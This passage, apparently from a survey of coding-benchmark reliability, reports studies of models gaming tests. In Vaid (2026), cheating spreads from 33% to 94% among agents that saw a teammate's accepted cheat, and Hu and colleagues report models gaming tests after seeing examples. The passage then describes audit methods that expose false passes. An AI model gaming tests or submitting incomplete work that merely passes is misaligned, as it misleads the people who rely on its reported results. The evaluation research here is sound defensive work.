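Later work supports parts of Anthropic's finding. Hu and colleagues, at Meta, used the same three tricks and a similar training method, and all four of their models learned to game the tests. This reproduces the first step, but their study examined how gaming passes from one agent to another, not sabotage or deception. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 study in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously, but that is also Anthropic's own work. Phan and colleagues cite an experiment in which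 agents trained on deliberately vulnerable tasks attacked other organisations' systems in a simulation, though they did so to get higher rewards.

The evidence that gaming spreads to other forms of gaming is therefore stronger than the evidence that it spreads to misconduct in general. Anthropic also gave its model information about the tricks, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in normal training. Khalifa and colleagues stress that gaming requires only a reward with a loophole, not a hidden aim. They leave open whether cheating examples in training data could also lead to deliberate deception.

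Gaming can also spread between agents without any training. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 33% of agents that had not yet seen another agent's work cheated when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. On a new problem with nothing to copy, the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

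Models differ greatly in how easily they learn to game tests from examples. Hu and colleagues showed agents ten passing programs that a test-gaming model had written for other tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 then gamed the tests on 85% of its own tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 77%, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Fewer gamed programs got through when the agent or a separate reviewer checked the code before submission, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

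## Checking whether passing solutions are correct

A reviewer who looks only for programs that game the tests will miss programs that attempt the task but get it wrong. These programs have passed the tests, so the reviewer has to check them against the task's requirements.

### Auditing a single pass

The auditor starts with three copies of the project: the unfixed code, the reference solution and the submission. The audit then has five steps:

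1. Run the existing tests on all three copies. A test that passes on the unfixed code cannot show that the submission fixed anything.
2. Break the task's instructions into separate requirements.
3. Find the requirements that no test covers.
4. Where the submission seems to violate one of these, write a test that the reference passes and the submission fails.
5. Confirm that the task really asked for the behaviour under test.

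*TestJack* calls a test that meets all these conditions a witness. Anyone who doubts the verdict can rerun it.

The first step, checking that the tests fail on the unfixed code, is easy to skip. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes that coding agents wrote and maintainers merged. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the slow, unfixed code.

For the later steps, take the second-largest problem again, with `sorted(xs)[-2]` as the submission and only the two public examples as tests. Suppose the reference solution begins with the line `if not xs: return None`. An auditor might think of these four tests:

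| New test | Reference | Submission | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 4, 1] gives 1 | pass | fail | The task says "distinct", so the submission is wrong |
| [4, 4, 1] gives 4 | fail | pass | The test is wrong |
| None gives None | pass | fail | The task promises a list, so the difference is harmless |
| [8, 6] gives 6 | pass | pass | No evidence against the submission |

An auditor who writes tests from the task alone may misread the task and produce a test like the second one. Running the reference solution exposes that mistake. An auditor who works from the reference alone will produce tests like the third, because any difference from the reference's behaviour looks like a fault. OpenAI found that tests from pull requests can be too strict for the same reason. The audit of AtCoder's tests could compare several accepted solutions, but a repository task usually has only one reference,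 so the fifth step matters more for repository tasks.

The procedure cannot find a fault that the reference shares. If the reference also returned 4 for [4, 4, 1], the auditor would throw away the correct test.

### An audit of 4,487 passing attempts

In October 2026, *TestJack* automated this procedure with GPT-5.5. One agent reads the task, the reference, the existing tests and the submission. It looks for new code that the tests never run, signs of gaming, and other faults. It also plants bugs to see which behaviour the tests leave unchecked. A second agent then judges each new test against the task's instructions, without using the reference to decide what the task requires. If the submission fails at least one valid test, the pass counts as refuted.

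One solution that passed but was shown to be wrong is for Navidrome, a music server in SWE-Bench Pro. The task was to record the image files that belong to each album, which required a new database column. The only graded test checks that the program finds a file called cover.jpg in a folder. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the part that finds the files but never created the column, so the program had nowhere to store them. The witness, the test that shows the error, sets up a temporary database with the project's own code and looks for the column. Some of Navidrome's older tests also fail on this patch, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

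Another example concerns Open Library, where a program moves readers' notes from one book record to another. If a note conflicts with one already at the destination, the program has to keep both and count the failure. The graded test contains only one conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch reports 1 however many conflicts there are, and it cancels the whole move, including notes that have no conflict. The instructions mention "one failure" in an example, so always reporting 1 doesn't by itself prove that the model was gaming the test. *TestJack* relies more on the patch's failure to move notes without conflicts and on a shared function that still deletes conflicting notes.

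The audit covered attempts by Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% → 16.5% |
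| All | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) | 50.6% → 33.2% |

The overall figure depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the refutations. On the other four benchmarks together, the audit refuted 18.6% of passes.

The audit found surprisingly many false passes in DeepSWE (a benchmark, not the DeepSWE-preview model mentioned earlier). Its builders wrote 113 new tasks for 91 repositories instead of collecting old pull requests. Tuzikov adds that nobody had published solutions to these tasks, which protects the benchmark against memorisation. The builders also wrote the tests by hand, intending them to accept any program with the requested behaviour. But that aim mainly prevents false fails, and the audit was looking for false passes.

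The difference between 7.6% and 43.5% reflects more than test quality. The attempts on SWE-bench Verified all came from GPT-5.6 Sol, while those on DeepSWE came from several models and agents. Tasks with more requirements also give a model more chances to miss one. In the Navidrome task, the tests didn't check seven of the eight requirements. If a model met each of seven untested requirements 95% of the time, independently, about 30% of its attempts would violate at least one.

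### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Running a test shows that the submission behaves differently from the reference, but not whether the task required the reference's behaviour. In this audit, a model made that judgement.

The judgement is hardest when a requirement is only implied. *TestJack* settles such cases by counting how many models skip the requirement. A model "skips" a requirement if most of its passing attempts at the task fail the test for it. If more than half of the models skip an implied requirement, *TestJack* attributes the failures to the instructions and doesn't count them. Otherwise the failures count, on the assumption that a careful reader could have worked out the requirement. Failures on a requirement stated in the instructions always count, however many models skip it.

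One DeepSWE task asks for a program that reports a failed service as recovered after a set number of successful checks. When that number is two, the reference solution resets its counter before reporting the recovery, so it gives the count as 0. All seven passing attempts reported the recovery correctly but gave the count as 2. The instructions don't say when to reset the counter, and either choice is reasonable, so the audit counted none of the seven attempts as wrong. At least one requirement is ambiguous in this way in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks.

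Counting models is a practical rule, but it can be too lenient or too strict. Several models may misread a task in the same way, or, as the paper acknowledges, they may recognise a requirement and skip it because training on test results gives no credit for untested work. In either case, the audit would not count a real fault. It does count skipping an unstated requirement as a fault when 40% of the models skip it, although a human reviewer might well call that requirement debatable.

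### A cheaper audit and its disagreements

Auditing each attempt separately takes a lot of work, and attempts at the same task often share a fault. The version that takes less work first writes tests from the task, the reference and the existing suite. It then audits up to three randomly chosen attempts per task and runs any witness it finds on all the other attempts at that task.

In one DeepSWE task, models had to add a new way of storing cookies to a Python library for web requests. Forty-two attempts passed the official tests. The cheaper version wrote nine tests before looking at any attempt, and two of them caught 11 wrong attempts. Nine of these crashed when given the new cookie store for a single request, although the instructions required it to work wherever the library accepts cookies. Witnesses from the sampled attempts then caught 13 more.

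The researchers ran this cheaper version on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon for $4,037, about 85% less than the full audit would cost. It refuted 72.4% (about 916) of the 1,265 attempts that the full audit had refuted. But it refuted 1,863 attempts in total, so slightly more than half of its refutations were of attempts that the full audit had not refuted.

This disagreement also casts doubt on the full audit. If the shared witnesses are sound, the full audit missed more than 900 wrong programs, and its refutation rate is too low. But *TestJack* attributes most of the disagreement to vague instructions. If so, the second agent approved tests for behaviour that the task didn't clearly require, and some of the full audit's refutations may rely on similar tests. The reported precision and recall can't show which explanation is right, because they treat the full audit as correct. People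 would have to check a random sample of the refutations, which the witnesses make fairly easy. Until someone does, 34.4% is a rough estimate, though cases such as the missing database column leave little doubt that many of the passes are false.

### Strengthening tests before submissions arrive

A benchmark builder can also improve the tests once, before seeing any submissions. SWE-ABS, the method by Yu and colleagues that lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified, does this in two stages. In the first stage, a model writes new tests from the issue, the developers' fix and the original tests. It loosens any of these new tests that depend on details of the fix, then adds tests for relevant lines of code that no test runs.

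In the second stage, a model writes subtly wrong versions of the developers' fix that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version is wrong. If a wrong version also passes the new tests, the system writes another test to reject it. If a harmless version fails, the system loosens the test that it failed.

The 30 leading agents had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, but 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed the strengthened tests. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of these failing patches and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

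The researchers inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 whose new tests wrongly required some detail of the developers' fix, and corrected those tests by hand. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the rejections from 2,184 to 1,683. About a tenth of the tasks account for almost a quarter of the rejections, so the total depends a good deal on how well the researchers corrected the tests. As Wu and colleagues point out, the 10.6% that the researchers report as a false-negative rate is the share of tasks with a faulty new test (53 of 500), not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

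SWE-ABS rejected 19.8% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, while *TestJack* rejected 7.6%. The patches in the SWE-ABS study came from 2025, before GPT-5.6 Sol, and a newer model may make fewer mistakes. SWE-ABS also doesn't require each failure to match something in the task's instructions, so it may reject more patches over harmless differences. Running both methods on the same patches would help separate these two explanations.

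*TestJack* evaluates SWE-ABS on the same three benchmarks as the paper's cheaper audit. SWE-ABS found only 9.9% of the attempts that the paper's full audit had refuted. Comparing the two stages of the paper's own system is more informative, because the method is otherwise similar. The tests it wrote before seeing any attempt found 13.4% of the refuted attempts, and auditing up to three attempts per task raised this to 72.4%. Many faults evidently depend on how a particular program works, which is hard to predict from the task. The comparison still favours methods that examine submissions, because the full audit used as the reference also examines them.

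UTBoost, an earlier system for adding tests, strengthened only 10 of the 500 tasks and rejected 105 of the same 11,041 patches. Its developers also found that the benchmark's software sometimes misread test output. According to Wu and colleagues, correcting this changed the result for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

PatchDiff runs a patch and the developers' fix on the same generated inputs and looks for differences. In a study of 877 passing patches from three systems, running all of each project's tests, instead of the benchmark's selection, exposed 68 wrong patches. PatchDiff found differences in 260, and 215 of these had passed the full set of project tests. The researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not tell whether the other 51 were correct. The share of wrong patches in that sample could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 95%.

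### Counting false fails as well as false passes

Running more tests on a fixed set of patches can only reduce the number that pass, even if the newly rejected patches are correct. A test suite that rejected every patch would catch all the wrong ones, but it would also reject all the correct ones. Wu and colleagues, in their November 2026 review of 33 studies of patch correctness, therefore ask researchers to report how many wrong patches a method catches, how many correct ones it keeps, and how many it leaves undecided.

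PATCH-SIM, an older method, judges a patch by how it changes a program's execution traces. In its original evaluation, it rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and none of the 29 correct ones. But it also rejected 16 of 194 fixes by the projects' own developers, because some of those fixes legitimately changed how the program ran. A later study used PATCH-SIM to filter the output of ten repair tools. The filter removed wrong patches, but the number of times a tool's first choice was correct fell from 176 to 127, so users would have ended up with fewer working repairs.

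Tuzikov measured the same trade-off in his robot benchmark. His original grading rule, which checks each simulated run separately, accepted all five correct fixes and all 11 patches that hid a fault. A statistical rule that compares the runs as a group rejected four of the faulty patches and none of the correct fixes. A stricter setting rejected seven faulty patches but also one correct fix. The samples are small, but without the correct fixes, the stricter setting would have looked best.

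The audit behind the success rates in the *TestJack* table subtracts false passes but doesn't check failed attempts, because it assumes that the original tests require nothing beyond the task. OpenAI's audit found that this is untrue of many SWE-Bench Pro tasks, so the 36.4% for that benchmark may understate the true success rate.

The labels used to evaluate these methods can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. On closer inspection, ten of those labels were wrong and the other six flags were false alarms. In another study, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers per patch, and all five agreed on 118 (62%). Some patches have no verdict that everyone would accept, and labelling them "correct" or "wrong" makes a method's error rates look more certain than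 they are.

### What maintainers reject

A patch can do everything the task asked and still be unfit for the project because it is hard to read, duplicates existing code or ignores the project's conventions. Ordinary tests don't detect these problems, but maintainers look for them when deciding whether to merge a change.

METR (2026), an organisation that studies the capabilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers to review patches as they would in real life. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, and were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch. Five models had written 296 of the patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 47 were original human patches that the projects had merged.

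The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some rejections reflect differences of opinion or changed standards. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests.

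The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to solve the problem. Better tests could have caught the last two. GPT-5 was particularly weak on code quality compared with the Claude models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose. Many more patches passed the tests, but the maintainers rejected them for code quality alone, so the benchmark score overstated the improvement.

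The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. METR found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues. That is encouraging, but the sample was small and not random. Aggarwal and Hu found many more cases where tests had probably rejected a valid solution, on tasks they had flagged as too strict.

The comparison with human patches is uneven. The models had a single attempt, whereas the human patches had already been through the usual comments and revision. A maintainer might also have recognised an old fix. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures may not apply to current models. As METR says, better instructions or a round of feedback might fix many of the problems.

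METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) reviewed 15 patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for two large projects. Four had passed the developers' tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't work properly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four, about a third of the time the original developers took for the whole task. Four patches are too few for reliable percentages, and both projects have unusually high standards.

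Merge rates are much higher in everyday use. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects on GitHub merged 475 of 567 pull requests written with the help of agents (84%), compared with 516 of 567 human ones (91%). This is consistent with METR's result, because a person presumably chose which changes to submit and could improve them after comments, while the benchmark patches went to the maintainers as the models had left them.

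Reviewers also judge a change partly by who wrote it. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of reviewers said they would probably accept a human's new tests without further explanation if the automated checks passed, compared with 61.5% for an AI's new tests. Hiding the source of each patch, as METR did, keeps this preference from affecting the result.

A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that code is correct. *Merged, Not Measured* tested 30 merged performance fixes written by AI agents. Only 18 delivered the improvement the study required, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down.
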